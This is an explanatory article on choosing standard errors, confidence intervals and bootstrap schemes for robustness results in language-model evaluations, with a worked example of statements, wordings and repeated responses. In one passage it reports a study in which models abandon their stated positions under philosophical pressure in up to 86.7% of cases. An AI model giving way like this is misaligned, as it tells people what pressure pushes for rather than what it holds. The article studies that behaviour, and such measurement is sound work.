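# Choosing statistical uncertainty measures for robustness results in model evaluations

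## What does a robustness test measure, and what does its error bar mean?

A robustness test measures whether an AI model's answers stay the same when the wording changes. Researchers give a language model the same statement or question in several phrasings that mean the same thing, often several times each, and score how consistent the answers are. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray quotation marks, paraphrases and other changes to standard question sets without changing the right answers. Average performance fell by up to about 21%, and a single kind of change altered the ranking of six freely downloadable models in 63% of cases.

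Reports usually give the result of a robustness test as a score with a plus-or-minus figure. That figure can mean several different things, and the right meaning depends on how the data are structured.

### Statements, wordings and responses

The data have three levels: statements, wordings and responses. A statement is a claim, question or scenario with a fixed meaning. Each statement is put to the model in different wordings, and each wording can have several responses, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random and can answer an identical prompt differently the second time. In a spreadsheet, every response would have its own row, with columns for the statement (*i*), the wording (*j*), the response number (*k*) and the score (*y*ᵢⱼₖ).

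Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, built a full version of this. They took 239 policy statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries and used ChatGPT to write three paraphrases of each. They also made negated and reversed versions, which ought to flip the answer. They put each statement into six instruction templates, such as "Do you agree or disagree?", with the answer options in both orders. They drew 30 responses to each resulting prompt.

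Their design mixes two kinds of wording, paraphrases and templates, which behave differently in the statistics. A paraphrase rewords one statement. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used only paraphrases, five for each of roughly 53,000 exam-style questions, and the third paraphrase of one question is unrelated to the third paraphrase of the next. A template is a shared wording that the tester applies to every statement. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports scores under five templates, so it makes sense to ask how the model did under one template across the whole test.

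Many tests leave out the bottom level, repeated responses to exactly the same prompt. Variation between those responses is response noise. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, with three paraphrases of each issue, one response to each paraphrase, and the randomness setting deliberately high. If a model changes sides between two paraphrases, the wording may be the cause, or the model might have changed sides on a second run of the same paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt once, so they treat their estimate of wording sensitivity as an upper bound.

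### Scoring a response

Each response needs a numerical score, and the simplest is binary, 1 or 0. If the question has a right answer, 1 means correct. For questions without one, such as those about political opinions, the tester can record which side the response takes. Ceron and colleagues, for example, searched each response for one of the two option labels, mapped the label to "for" or "against", and left out unclear responses. The tester can also score whether the model keeps a position it took earlier.

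Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, did the last of these with a graded score. Their 90 questions present a model with philosophical arguments against a position, for instance that no stable self exists to hold it. These arguments go well beyond rewording, but the same scoring can be used for reworded questions. A second model compares the response under pressure with the response to a plain version of the question and gives 0 if the model held its position, 1 if it partly gave way and 2 if it gave way completely. The main published figure reduces this scale to yes or no by counting both 1 and 2 as giving way.

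That choice greatly affects the measured gap between models. On the collapsed score, Ministral 8B gave way in 86.7% of cases and Nemotron 3 Super 120B in 23.3%. If only complete reversals count, the figures are 12.2% and 10.0%. The argument for collapsing is that the finer labels are less reliable. The judge agreed with human annotators on 77.6% of responses with two labels and on 61.8% with three. A binary score also makes the arithmetic easier, and the running example below uses one.

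### The common summaries

A robustness score is any number that summarises how stable a model's answers are across different wordings. Half a dozen are in common use, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a model responds five times to each of five wordings of one statement. Starting with the original wording, it keeps its position in 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2 of the five responses.

| Summary | Definition | This statement |
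|---|---|---|
| Mean score | average over all responses | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| Drop from the original wording | average under the original minus average under the rewordings | 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| Range between wordings | best wording's average minus worst wording's average | 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.60 |
| Standard deviation between wordings | typical distance of the wording averages from their own mean | 0.24 |
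| Worst wording | lowest wording average | 0.40 |
| Strict consistency | share of statements with the same answer under every wording | fails: the fifth wording's majority answer differs |

Definitions vary slightly between papers. Romanou and colleagues measure the drop to the worst rewording instead of the average one. Their results also show why a drop differs from a range. When they padded prompts with stray characters, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average drop of 1.87 percentage points but a range of 3.32, which can only happen if the model scored higher on some padded prompts than on the clean ones.

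For a whole test, the result also depends on whether the tester averages over statements before or after comparing wordings. If each statement has its own paraphrases, the tester calculates a range for each statement and then averages the ranges. If all statements share the same templates, the tester can first average the results for each template over all statements and then compare those averages. In that case, if switching templates makes the model get one statement wrong and another right, the two changes can cancel out.

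Accuracy can stay the same even when the grades on many questions change, because the gains and losses cancel. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions with the randomness switched off. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B showed zero drop in accuracy between the original wordings and a majority vote across all wordings. Yet the majority grade differed from the original wording's grade on 23% of the questions, and the model's answers received at least two different grades on 39%.

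Strict consistency detects these flips. According to the marks in Alali and colleagues' results, GPT-5 took one side under all three paraphrases on 23 of the 24 issues, and Mistral-7B did so on only 13. Adding wordings can lower strict consistency but never raise it, so a figure from three paraphrases is not directly comparable with a figure from five. A model that is wrong in the same way every time is also perfectly consistent, whereas Faghih and colleagues' strict measure counts only questions that a model gets right under every wording.

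### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation describes how far individual values lie from their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, where the average is calculated by dividing by one less than the number of values.

The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if someone repeated the whole study many times with new samples. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) illustrates how this differs from the standard deviation of individual measurements. In its hypothetical study, 36 people have a mean fasting blood sugar of 106 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 30, so about 95% of individuals should lie within two standard deviations of the mean, between 46 and 166. If a researcher repeated the study with 36 other people, the new mean would not be exactly 106. Habibzadeh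 simulated 10,000 such repeats, and the standard deviation of the 10,000 means, which is the standard error, was 5.01.

Nobody has to run the repeats, because for independent measurements a formula gives nearly the same answer from a single study:

standard error = standard deviation / √*n* = 30 / √36 = 5.

Blood sugar varies a lot between people, but the average is fairly well known. Measuring four times as many people would halve the standard error but leave the standard deviation at about 30, since people would differ as much as before. The spread can also be small when the average is uncertain. If a model scores exactly 0.75 under every template in a test with only four statements, the spread between wordings is zero, but the model's average on statements of that kind is still very poorly known.

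Standard deviations and standard errors are easy to confuse because papers can print them in the same format. Ceron and colleagues report results in the form 0.60 (.03), where the parentheses hold a standard deviation across templates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the form 65.5% (0.7%), where they hold a standard error. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reports a standard deviation with its five-template results, 5.7 points for the trained model on one of the two measures. That number describes how much the model's behavior varies across templates, not how far the average might move in a new test.

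### Confidence intervals and coverage

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. For a reasonably large sample the usual 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × standard error,

which for the blood sugar study, with 1.96 rounded up to 2, runs from 96 to 116. A bar that extends only one standard error each way is a much weaker claim: according to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, it amounts to a 68% interval in large samples and only a 58% interval with three observations.

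The 95% describes the method used to compute the interval. If many researchers ran such studies and each computed an interval in this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value, provided that the assumptions behind the calculation were correct. Any one interval, such as 96 to 116, either contains the true value or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a 2016 guide to misinterpretations, lists as a common fallacy the belief that one particular published interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

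Coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain the true value. Any interval method should be judged by its coverage, because this can fall well below the stated confidence level. Suppose a tester computes a 95% interval using a standard error that is half the size it should be. The interval then reaches only 0.98 true standard errors to each side, and it will contain the true value about 67% of the time. A reader cannot see this from the printed interval, which just looks more precise.

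### A running example

A hypothetical test has 40 statements. Each has five wordings written for it alone, and the tester collects five responses to every wording, which makes 25 responses per statement and 1,000 in all. A response scores 1 if it matches the position the tester recorded beforehand for the model on that statement, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is 0.80.

The model keeps its position more often on some statements than on others, so responses to the same statement resemble one another. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variance (the standard deviation squared) that lies between statements. Here ρ = 0.3. A binary score with mean *p* has a total variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Of this, 0.048 lies between statements and 0.112 within them. The square root of 0.048 is about 0.22, so the rate at which the model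 keeps its position has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points across statements.

The same number can be read more directly as a measure of how well one response to a statement predicts another. If one response keeps the position, the chance that another response to that statement also keeps it is 0.86, compared with only 0.56 if the first response fails. With ρ = 0, both figures would be 0.80, because one response would carry no information about the next.

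The example treats all 25 responses to a statement as interchangeable, so two responses to the same wording are no more alike than two responses to different wordings. A real model may well do worse on one particular wording, but this simplification leaves only one correlation to track.

The quickest way to an error bar is to ignore the levels and treat the data as 1,000 yes-or-no results. Miller gives the formula for binary scores:

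standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) = 0.0126.

The formula for binary scores gives the same standard error as the earlier one, a standard deviation of 0.40 divided by the square root of 1,000. It holds only for binary scores. Miller points out that "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" also applied it to fractional scores, where it tends to give error bars that are too wide. In the running example, the 95% interval is 0.80 ± 0.025, or 0.775 to 0.825.

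It is still unclear whether 0.0126 is the right standard error. The formula assumes 1,000 independent draws, but the test collected 25 responses to each of 40 statements, and responses to the same statement resemble one another. It is also unclear whether a repeat of the test would draw new statements or only new responses to the same 40.

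## Which statements and wordings is the result meant to speak for?

A standard error depends on which parts of the test would stay the same in a repeat and which would be replaced. Writing 40 new statements of the same kind would usually change the score more than collecting new responses to the same 40. Which repeat to assume depends on the claim the result has to support, so the tester can't choose the right standard error before stating that claim.

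The 239 policy statements that Ceron and colleagues took from voting-advice questionnaires can be treated as the full set of interest or as a sample, depending on the claim. They are the full set if the claim is about how a model fills in those questionnaires, but a claim about the model's political leanings treats them as a sample of the many statements the questionnaires could have contained. The same choice applies to wordings. A company that sends every customer question through one fixed template needs to know how the model behaves under that template, while a claim that a model is robust to rephrasing also covers phrasings that nobody has tried.

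### Variance between statements and within them

The law of total variance splits the variance of the scores into two parts:

total variance = variance of statement means + average variance within statements.

A statement mean is the average score the model would get over an unlimited number of responses to that statement. In the running example, the total variance of 0.16 splits into 0.048 and 0.112. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two parts data variance and prediction variance.

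For a claim about only the statements tested, the standard error should include just the variance within statements, because a repeat with the same statements leaves their underlying means unchanged. A claim about all statements of the kind also needs the variance between statement means, because a repeat would draw new statements and their means could change the score too.

An example from Miller shows how much the standard error for a fixed set of questions can differ from the standard error for other questions of the same kind. In it, a model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions of a true/false test. The total variance is 1/4, of which 1/12 lies between questions and 1/6 within them. If the tester switches off the randomness, so that the model always gives its more probable answer, it consistently gets half the questions right and the other half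 wrong. The total variance is still 1/4, but it now lies entirely between questions. Every rerun of the same test gives exactly 50%, so the standard error for those questions is zero. As an estimate for other questions of the same kind, the score on a 100-question test still has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Wang uses similar numbers to warn that a model with 52 right answers out of 100 is not reliably better than one with 50, even if both would repeat their answers perfectly.

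The same shift appears in real data. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a coding test. Response noise made up most of the total noise at a high randomness setting, while variation between questions made up most of it at a low setting, and the total hardly changed.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the two targets formal names in its report NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite.

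A simple method averages the results over all *n* questions and computes the standard error by dividing their standard deviation by √*n*. According to *New Report*, NIST's own summary, the resulting interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. By the law of total variance, the standard deviation includes differences between questions, which belong in a claim about similar questions but not in a claim about only the questions tested. The method is valid for the broader claim only because *n* counts questions, so this reasoning does not justify the quick calculation for the running example, which counted responses.

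Whether two models differ significantly can depend on the choice of target. NIST points out that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is better on the test, but we can't conclude that it is better at the subject.

Tasks with similar average scores can differ in how much of the variance is between questions and how much is between repeated responses to the same question. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the models averaged roughly 83%: "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The models answered the same question more consistently on the table task, but their performance varied more from question to question. With equal numbers of questions and enough responses to each, the table task would therefore have the smaller standard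 error for benchmark accuracy but the larger one for generalized accuracy.

### The running example under both targets

For the 40 statements in the test, the standard error is

√(0.16 × 0.7 / 1000) = 0.0106,

where 0.7 is 1 − ρ, the share of the variance that lies within statements. For all statements of the kind it is 0.0362, because the variance between statements averages out over only 40 statements (the next section derives the figure). The 95% intervals run from 0.779 to 0.821 for the first claim and from 0.729 to 0.871 for the second.

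The naive standard error of 0.0126 fits neither claim. Its calculation includes the variance between statements, which the first claim should leave out, and divides that variance by 1,000, as if each response came from a different statement. The result is about 20% too large for the 40 statements and almost three times too small for statements of this kind in general. For the broader claim, a "95%" interval based on it would contain the true value only about half the time.

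Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured both errors on real results in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026). They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode and ran each problem five times per prompt. For the typical model, an interval calculated by pooling all 495 runs was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems themselves.

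The excess width for fixed problems is greater than in the running example because the median intraclass correlation was 0.74. On almost 80% of problems, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five, so a rerun would have changed their scores very little. In general, the pooled standard error is too large for a fixed set of problems by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), which is 1.2 when ρ is 0.3 and nearly 2 when ρ is 0.74.

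Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, recommends the fixed target for reporting performance on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. Ye shows that several interval methods designed for a wider population remain valid for the fixed target but produce wider intervals than necessary. Using the fixed-set interval for a general claim is a more serious mistake, because it overstates the precision of the result.

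The narrower, fixed-set interval also requires at least two runs per problem. As Zhou and colleagues note, a tester with only one run per problem cannot separate the variance within problems from the variance between them. Alali and colleagues collected one response to each paraphrase, so they could calculate this interval for their 24 political issues only by treating the three paraphrases of each issue as interchangeable.

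### Fixed and random factors

The running example also assumes that wordings add no variation beyond response noise, and the figure of 0.0106 holds only if that is true. If they do add variation, the tester has to decide whether the claim covers only the tested wordings or all reasonable ones.

In statistics, a factor is a feature of the design that takes several values, such as the statement, the wording or the model. A factor is fixed if a repeat of the evaluation would use the same values, and random if it would draw new ones from a larger set. Differences between a factor's values add to the standard error only if the factor is random.

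Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to show the effect of treating models as a random or fixed factor. Three language models rate 120 written requests by learners of English, using four wordings of the same instructions. A reliability coefficient from 0 to 1 gives the share of the variance in average ratings that reflects lasting differences between the requests. With one rating per combination of model and wording, the same ratings give a coefficient of 0.93 if the models are random and 0.98 if they are fixed. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the narrower claim about how this panel of models judges the requests, and asks authors to report which claim they are making.

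The same choice affects the running example if the model's responses depend on wording. Suppose differences between wordings of the same statement account for 0.02 of the 0.112 variance, and response noise accounts for the other 0.092. The rate at which the model keeps its position then has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points across wordings of a statement. The test has 200 wordings, five for each of 40 statements.

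| The claim covers | A repeat would replace | Standard error if wordings add nothing | Standard error if wordings carry 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| these statements in these wordings | responses | 0.0106 | √(0.092/1000) = 0.0096 |
| these statements in any reasonable wording | wordings and responses | 0.0106 | √(0.02/200 + 0.092/1000) = 0.0139 |
| all statements of the kind in any reasonable wording | statements, wordings and responses | 0.0362 | 0.0373 |

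For a fixed set of statements, extending the claim to new wordings raises the standard error by almost half. For the broadest claim, the wordings add little to the standard error because the differences between statements are much larger. The table has no row for new statements in the old wordings, since a new statement needs its own paraphrases. With shared templates that combination is possible, but the variance from wordings no longer averages out over statements.

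Treating wording as a random factor requires a defined set of wordings to draw from, and "any reasonable wording" is vague. Kishore calls the definition a substantive decision. A paraphrase that adds a criterion to the instructions is a different test, while near-identical paraphrases hide the variation the tester wants to measure. Kishore advises settling the meaning first, varying only features that should not matter, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent. Whether the set should include typos and stray quotation marks, like those Romanou and colleagues added, depends on who will type the prompts.

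Representing the set also takes more than a few wordings. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts, including a basic one and one that elicits step-by-step reasoning, as samples from a broader universe of commonly used strategies. Three is very few for that purpose. In Kishore's simulation, the variance between prompts estimated from four wordings was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore suggests six to ten vetted paraphrases. A tester with only two or three can still treat them as fixed and limit the claim to those wordings.

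### Hand-picked statements

The standard error for generalising to other statements of the same kind treats the 40 statements as a random sample, but test builders rarely sample at random. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used any random sampling and 7.0% used it exclusively. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was readily accessible. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent LeetCode problems, and they say that generalising their results to a wider population is an idealisation.

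A critic can therefore object that hand-picked statements are not a random sample, so the standard error of 0.0362 measures the variation of a draw that never took place. The objection is serious because a standard error does not account for biased selection. Suppose the tester chose statements on which models are known to waver, and the true mean for all such statements is 0.90. The interval from 0.729 to 0.871 excludes that mean. Testing four hundred statements chosen in the same way would only narrow the interval around the same wrong value. Bean and colleagues give a real example. Questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators contain numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so they do not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

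Miller supposes that the questions were drawn from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population, which lets the analyst study the underlying skill instead of the particular questions. This works, but the population then consists of the statements the tester would have produced by continuing to write in the same way. The calculation does not ensure that these resemble the statements users will bring.

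Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, state this limit for a test of 128 office tasks built at the company Iterate.ai. Their interval concerns whether one system would still beat another on "a comparably constructed bank" of tasks, and they say it does not extend to business tasks in general. They report the scores themselves without a standard error, reasoning that the test covers every task in the bank. That reasoning covers the choice of tasks but not response noise. They ran each system once, and a second run on the same 128 tasks could give a different score.

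A tester can also limit the claim to these 40 statements and report 0.0106. This requires no assumption about how the statements were chosen, and for some purposes it is enough. Wang's example is a driving theory test with a published list of questions. Most robustness tests are different, because few readers care about 40 particular statements for their own sake. A tester who reports the narrow interval under a heading such as "robustness of the model" is still making a general claim. For that claim, 0.0362 is the better figure, together with an account of where the statements came from. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) calls for such an account and for a discussion of how non-random selection affects the conclusions. If the tester can list the whole population, as with the items in a set of questionnaires, drawing the 40 statements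 at random from that list removes the objection that they were not randomly selected.

A tester who knows how the model will be used can reweight the test prompts to match that use more closely. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, argue that no single set of weights is correct because the relevant mix of prompts depends on the application. When they tried different weights on four benchmarks, with models from the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, scores changed by up to 10% and models moved up to five places in the rankings. Their weights were either random or based on which prompts were similarly hard for the models, so the results show how much weights can matter but not which weights a particular user needs.

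In the running example, suppose that 30 of the statements are political, with a mean score of 0.76, and 10 are factual, with a mean of 0.92. Weighting every statement equally gives a score of 0.80. If the intended use is half political and half factual, the score becomes 0.84. The standard error for generalizing to other statements of the same kind rises to about 0.040, because 10 statements now carry half the weight. This assumes that scores vary equally within both groups. Reweighting corrects only for differences that the tester has identified and measured. If the 10 factual statements are easier than most factual statements, the new score is still too high.

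## Should the standard error be computed over responses or over statement averages?

For a claim about all statements of a kind, the tester should compute the standard error over statement averages. In the running example, this gives 0.0362, almost three times the naive 0.0126.

### The design effect

If the model responded to each statement the same way all 25 times, the last 24 responses would add no information, and the test would be worth 40 independent observations, one per statement. If responses to the same statement were no more alike than responses to different statements (ρ = 0), it would be worth 1,000. With ρ = 0.3 the number lies in between, and a short derivation gives it.

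Call the variance of a single response σ² (0.16 here), the number of responses per statement *m* (25) and the number of statements *n* (40). Two responses to the same statement have a covariance of ρσ², or 0.048. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus the covariance of every ordered pair of parts, and *m* responses form *m*(*m* − 1) such pairs. So for one statement

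variance of the total = *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

In the example, the 25 responses contribute 25 × 0.16 = 4 and the 600 pairs contribute 600 × 0.048 = 28.8. The naive calculation includes only the 4.

Turning the total into an average divides the variance by *m*², and averaging over *n* independent statements divides it by *n*:

variance of the mean score = (σ² / *nm*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

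The part before the brackets is the naive variance, and the part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation within groups multiplies the variance. Here the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size, 1,000 / 8.2 ≈ 122, so the 1,000 responses estimate the mean about as precisely as 122 responses to 122 different statements would. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which raises it from 0.0126 to 0.0362.

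Because *m* − 1 multiplies ρ, even a weak correlation can make the naive standard error much too small when there are many responses per statement. With ρ = 0.05 and 25 responses per statement, the design effect is 2.2, so the correct standard error is about 48% larger than the naive one.

### Statement averages

The tester can reach the same figure without estimating ρ at all. Average the 25 responses to each statement, which leaves 40 numbers, and apply the ordinary formula to those. Their standard deviation is 0.229, and

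0.229 / √40 = 0.0362.

The agreement is expected because the variance of a statement average is the variance between statements plus the response noise left after averaging. That sum is 0.048 + 0.112 / 25 = 0.0525, and its square root is 0.229. The spread of the 40 averages therefore already includes response noise, so no separate term is needed for it.

Using statement averages also handles correlations that the running example ignores. Suppose wordings of the same statement differ, with a variance of 0.02 as in the earlier table. Responses to the same wording are then more alike than responses to different wordings, so the simple design effect no longer applies. The standard deviation of the statement averages rises to 0.236, and dividing by √40 gives the correct standard error of 0.0373, even if the tester doesn't know why the averages differ.

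Averaging at too low a level still makes the standard error too small. If the tester averages the five responses to each wording and treats the 200 wording averages as independent, the standard error in the original example is 0.0188, about half what it should be. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, recommends grouping by the unit of randomization, which is whatever the tester would sample again for a new test. For most robustness tests, that is the statement. If a test contains five statements about rent control and five about fuel tax, written as sets, the set is the better unit because the tester would sample new sets.

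Some robustness scores already give one number per statement, such as the range between wordings or a strict-consistency mark of 1 or 0. These scores need no pooling, so the ordinary standard error formula applies directly to the 40 values. For repeated answers, Anthropic notes that Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, computes the standard error from question averages when the user sets its "epochs" parameter, which controls how many times each question runs.

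### The clustered formula

Miller gives a formula that works on the raw rows and adds back the missing pairs. With *N* for the total number of responses, and *r* and *s* for two different responses to statement *i*, it reads

SE² = SE²(naive) + (1/*N*²) Σᵢ Σᵣ Σₛ≠ᵣ (*y*ᵢᵣ − *ȳ*)(*y*ᵢₛ − *ȳ*).

The result is a clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists have long used for grouped data. In the running example, the model keeps its position on one statement in 10 of 25 responses. Each success is 0.2 above the overall mean and each failure is 0.8 below it. The squared deviations add up to 10, which is the statement's contribution to the naive calculation. The deviations themselves add up to −10, so the products over all pairs contribute another 90. On another statement, the model keeps its position in 20 of 25 responses. The squared deviations add up to 4 and the products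 over pairs to −4, so this statement adds nothing to the clustered variance, because its average equals the overall mean.

When every statement has the same number of responses, the squared clustered standard error is the sum of the squared deviations of the statement averages from their mean, divided by *n*², where *n* is the number of statements. The method based on statement averages divides the same sum by *n*(*n* − 1). For 40 statements, the clustered standard error is 0.0358 and the one computed from averages is 0.0362, though many statistics programs apply a correction that removes this difference. The difference matters only with few statements, which need other adjustments too.

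Miller warns that a pooled standard error over all the repeated answers "will be inconsistent", which in statistics means that the estimate does not settle on the right value as data accumulate. If the tester in the running example collected 1,000 responses to each statement, the naive standard error would fall to 0.002, while the correct one would level off at 0.035. The more responses the tester collects per statement, the more the naive standard error understates the uncertainty.

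The size of the error depends on the data. Miller (2024) measured it on three question sets with Anthropic's models of the time. The questions in these sets come in groups, and each has one answer, but the arithmetic is the same as for repeated responses. The last column below gives a rough ρ, calculated by solving the design-effect formula for ρ and treating all groups as the same size.

| Question set | What forms a group | Questions per group | Clustered SE ÷ naive SE | Implied ρ |
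|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | questions on one passage | about 16 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | one maths problem in ten languages | 10 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | questions on one exam text | about 3 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

MGSM is the closest to a robustness test, since translation changes the wording and keeps the meaning, and its implied ρ is about the same as in the running example. The ratios come from the models tested that year. A newer model that solves nearly every problem could have a quite different ρ, so a tester should compute ρ for that model instead of reusing these ratios.

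### Unequal numbers of responses

So far every statement has had 25 responses, so averaging over responses or over statements has given the same mean. Often the number of responses varies between statements. Ceron and colleagues, for instance, left out responses that took no clear side, so some statements had fewer usable responses than others. The tester then has to choose between two different means as well as two standard errors.

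Suppose 10 of the 40 statements look troublesome, so the tester collects 100 responses to each of them and 25 to each of the other 30. The model averages 0.65 on the ten and 0.85 on the rest. The score is still 0.80 if every statement counts equally, but it is 0.74 if every response counts equally, because those ten statements now supply 57% of the responses. The extra 750 responses have also made the pooled score less precise, with a standard error of about 0.044, against 0.036 for the score that weights statements equally.

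A clustered standard error computed on the raw rows applies to 0.74, the mean of all rows, because the formula uses deviations from that mean. To get the standard error for 0.80, the mean of the statement averages, the tester can average the responses to each statement first, or weight each row by one over the number of responses to its statement.

Weighting statements equally is the better default for a robustness test, because the number of responses per statement usually reflects the tester's budget or the model's refusals, not the statement's importance. If the test draws its prompts from usage logs, however, a question that users ask four times as often should count four times as much. The standard error calculation should still group those responses by question. Neither weighting corrects the bias that arises if the model gives unclear answers mainly on statements where its answers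 would otherwise have varied.

A mixed model is a compromise between the two weightings. It is a regression that gives each statement its own random offset and estimates how much the offsets vary. A statement with 25 usable responses therefore counts for more than one with two, but less than 12.5 times as much. The tidyverse documentation for vitals, an evaluation package for R, uses a mixed model in an example where three models each answer the same questions three times. The example treats the question as the independent unit and fits an offset for each question.

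With binary or graded scores, such a model usually works in log-odds, and its baseline describes a typical statement. If the average rate is well above one half, the baseline converted back to a rate is higher than that average, so it would be above 0.80 in the running example. Ignoring the repeats makes a single model's mean score look too certain, as Miller warns. The tidyverse page warns instead that ignoring them will "under-power" the analysis, making real differences harder to detect. That warning applies to comparing models on shared questions, where the correlation between their scores makes the estimated difference more precise.

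### Resampling whole statements

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulation instead of a formula. The computer draws a new data set of the same size from the observed one, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the score, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. When each statement has several responses, the tester has to decide which unit to draw. Drawing the 1,000 responses individually reproduces the naive standard error of 0.0126, so bootstrapping does not by itself correct for pooling the responses.

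In 2026 the job-search company Indeed compared five schemes on simulated data. The simulated model sorted inputs into four categories with a true accuracy of 0.70. Each trial used 200 inputs with up to five runs per input, and each interval used 5,000 resamples. Indeed ran 2,000 trials, enough to measure coverage to within about one percentage point. The table gives the results for five runs per input, except in the first row. Width is the distance from the lower end of the interval to the upper end.

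| Scheme | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| one run per input, draw inputs | 96.0% | 0.127 |
| draw inputs, then one of the five runs for each | 100.0% | 0.127 |
| draw inputs, keep all five runs | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| draw inputs, then draw five runs again within each | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| take the majority answer of the five runs, then draw inputs | 0.0% | 0.089 |

The third scheme, the cluster bootstrap, has the right coverage and the narrowest interval. It works because it resamples whole statements, each with its 25 responses. This imitates the repeat test that the claim is about, which would use new statements and collect new responses to each. For a mean score with equal numbers of responses per statement, the cluster bootstrap gives the same variance as the clustered formula, apart from simulation error.

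Drawing responses again within each drawn statement counts the response noise twice, because the observed averages already include it. How much this matters depends on ρ. In Indeed's simulation, ρ was only about 0.025 because inputs differed solely through their category, so nearly all the variance was response noise. Counting that noise twice should widen the interval by about 31%, which is what Indeed observed. In the running example, with ρ at 0.3 and 25 responses per statement, it widens the interval by only 4%.

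A formula can also count response noise twice. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, correctly split the variance of a benchmark score into a part within prompts and a part between them. But they estimate the between-prompt part with the variance of the observed prompt averages, which already includes some response noise, and then add the response noise again. This overstates the variance by exactly as much as two-level resampling does. The excess is barely noticeable with the 50 responses per prompt they collected, but with three or five the formula will give intervals that are noticeably too wide.

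Drawing a single run per input also makes the interval too wide, because the score averages all five runs while the interval describes the uncertainty of a score based on one. In the running example, it would give a standard error of 0.063 instead of 0.036.

The majority vote fails completely because taking the majority answer changes the quantity being estimated, not because of resampling. If a model is right 70% of the time on every question, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time, so an interval centred near 0.78 will usually miss 0.70. Coverage in the simulation was already down to 6.7% with three runs. Indeed therefore recommends voting only if the deployed system also votes. The vote can still be a sensible score in a robustness test. If the rates at which the model keeps its position follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the majority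 response in the running example keeps the position on about 87% of statements. That figure measures the share of statements on which the model usually keeps its position, so it shouldn't be reported as a more precise version of the 0.80.

None of the five schemes in Indeed's simulation pools all the responses as if they were independent, so it doesn't test pooling. Pooling would have done little harm there anyway, because five runs at a ρ of 0.025 give a design effect of only 1.1. The simulation is good evidence for choosing among the remedies, but the evidence that pooling is dangerous comes from data with a higher ρ, such as Miller's question sets and the LeetCode results of Zhou and colleagues.

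The bootstrap isn't needed for a plain mean score. When Indeed also tried the normal interval on the input averages, it contained the true value 94.7% of the time and was practically the same width as the bootstrap interval. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling or the score is complicated, while Indeed prefers it as a general habit because the same few lines of code handle scores for which nobody has derived a formula. Either method is fine as long as whole statements are the unit.

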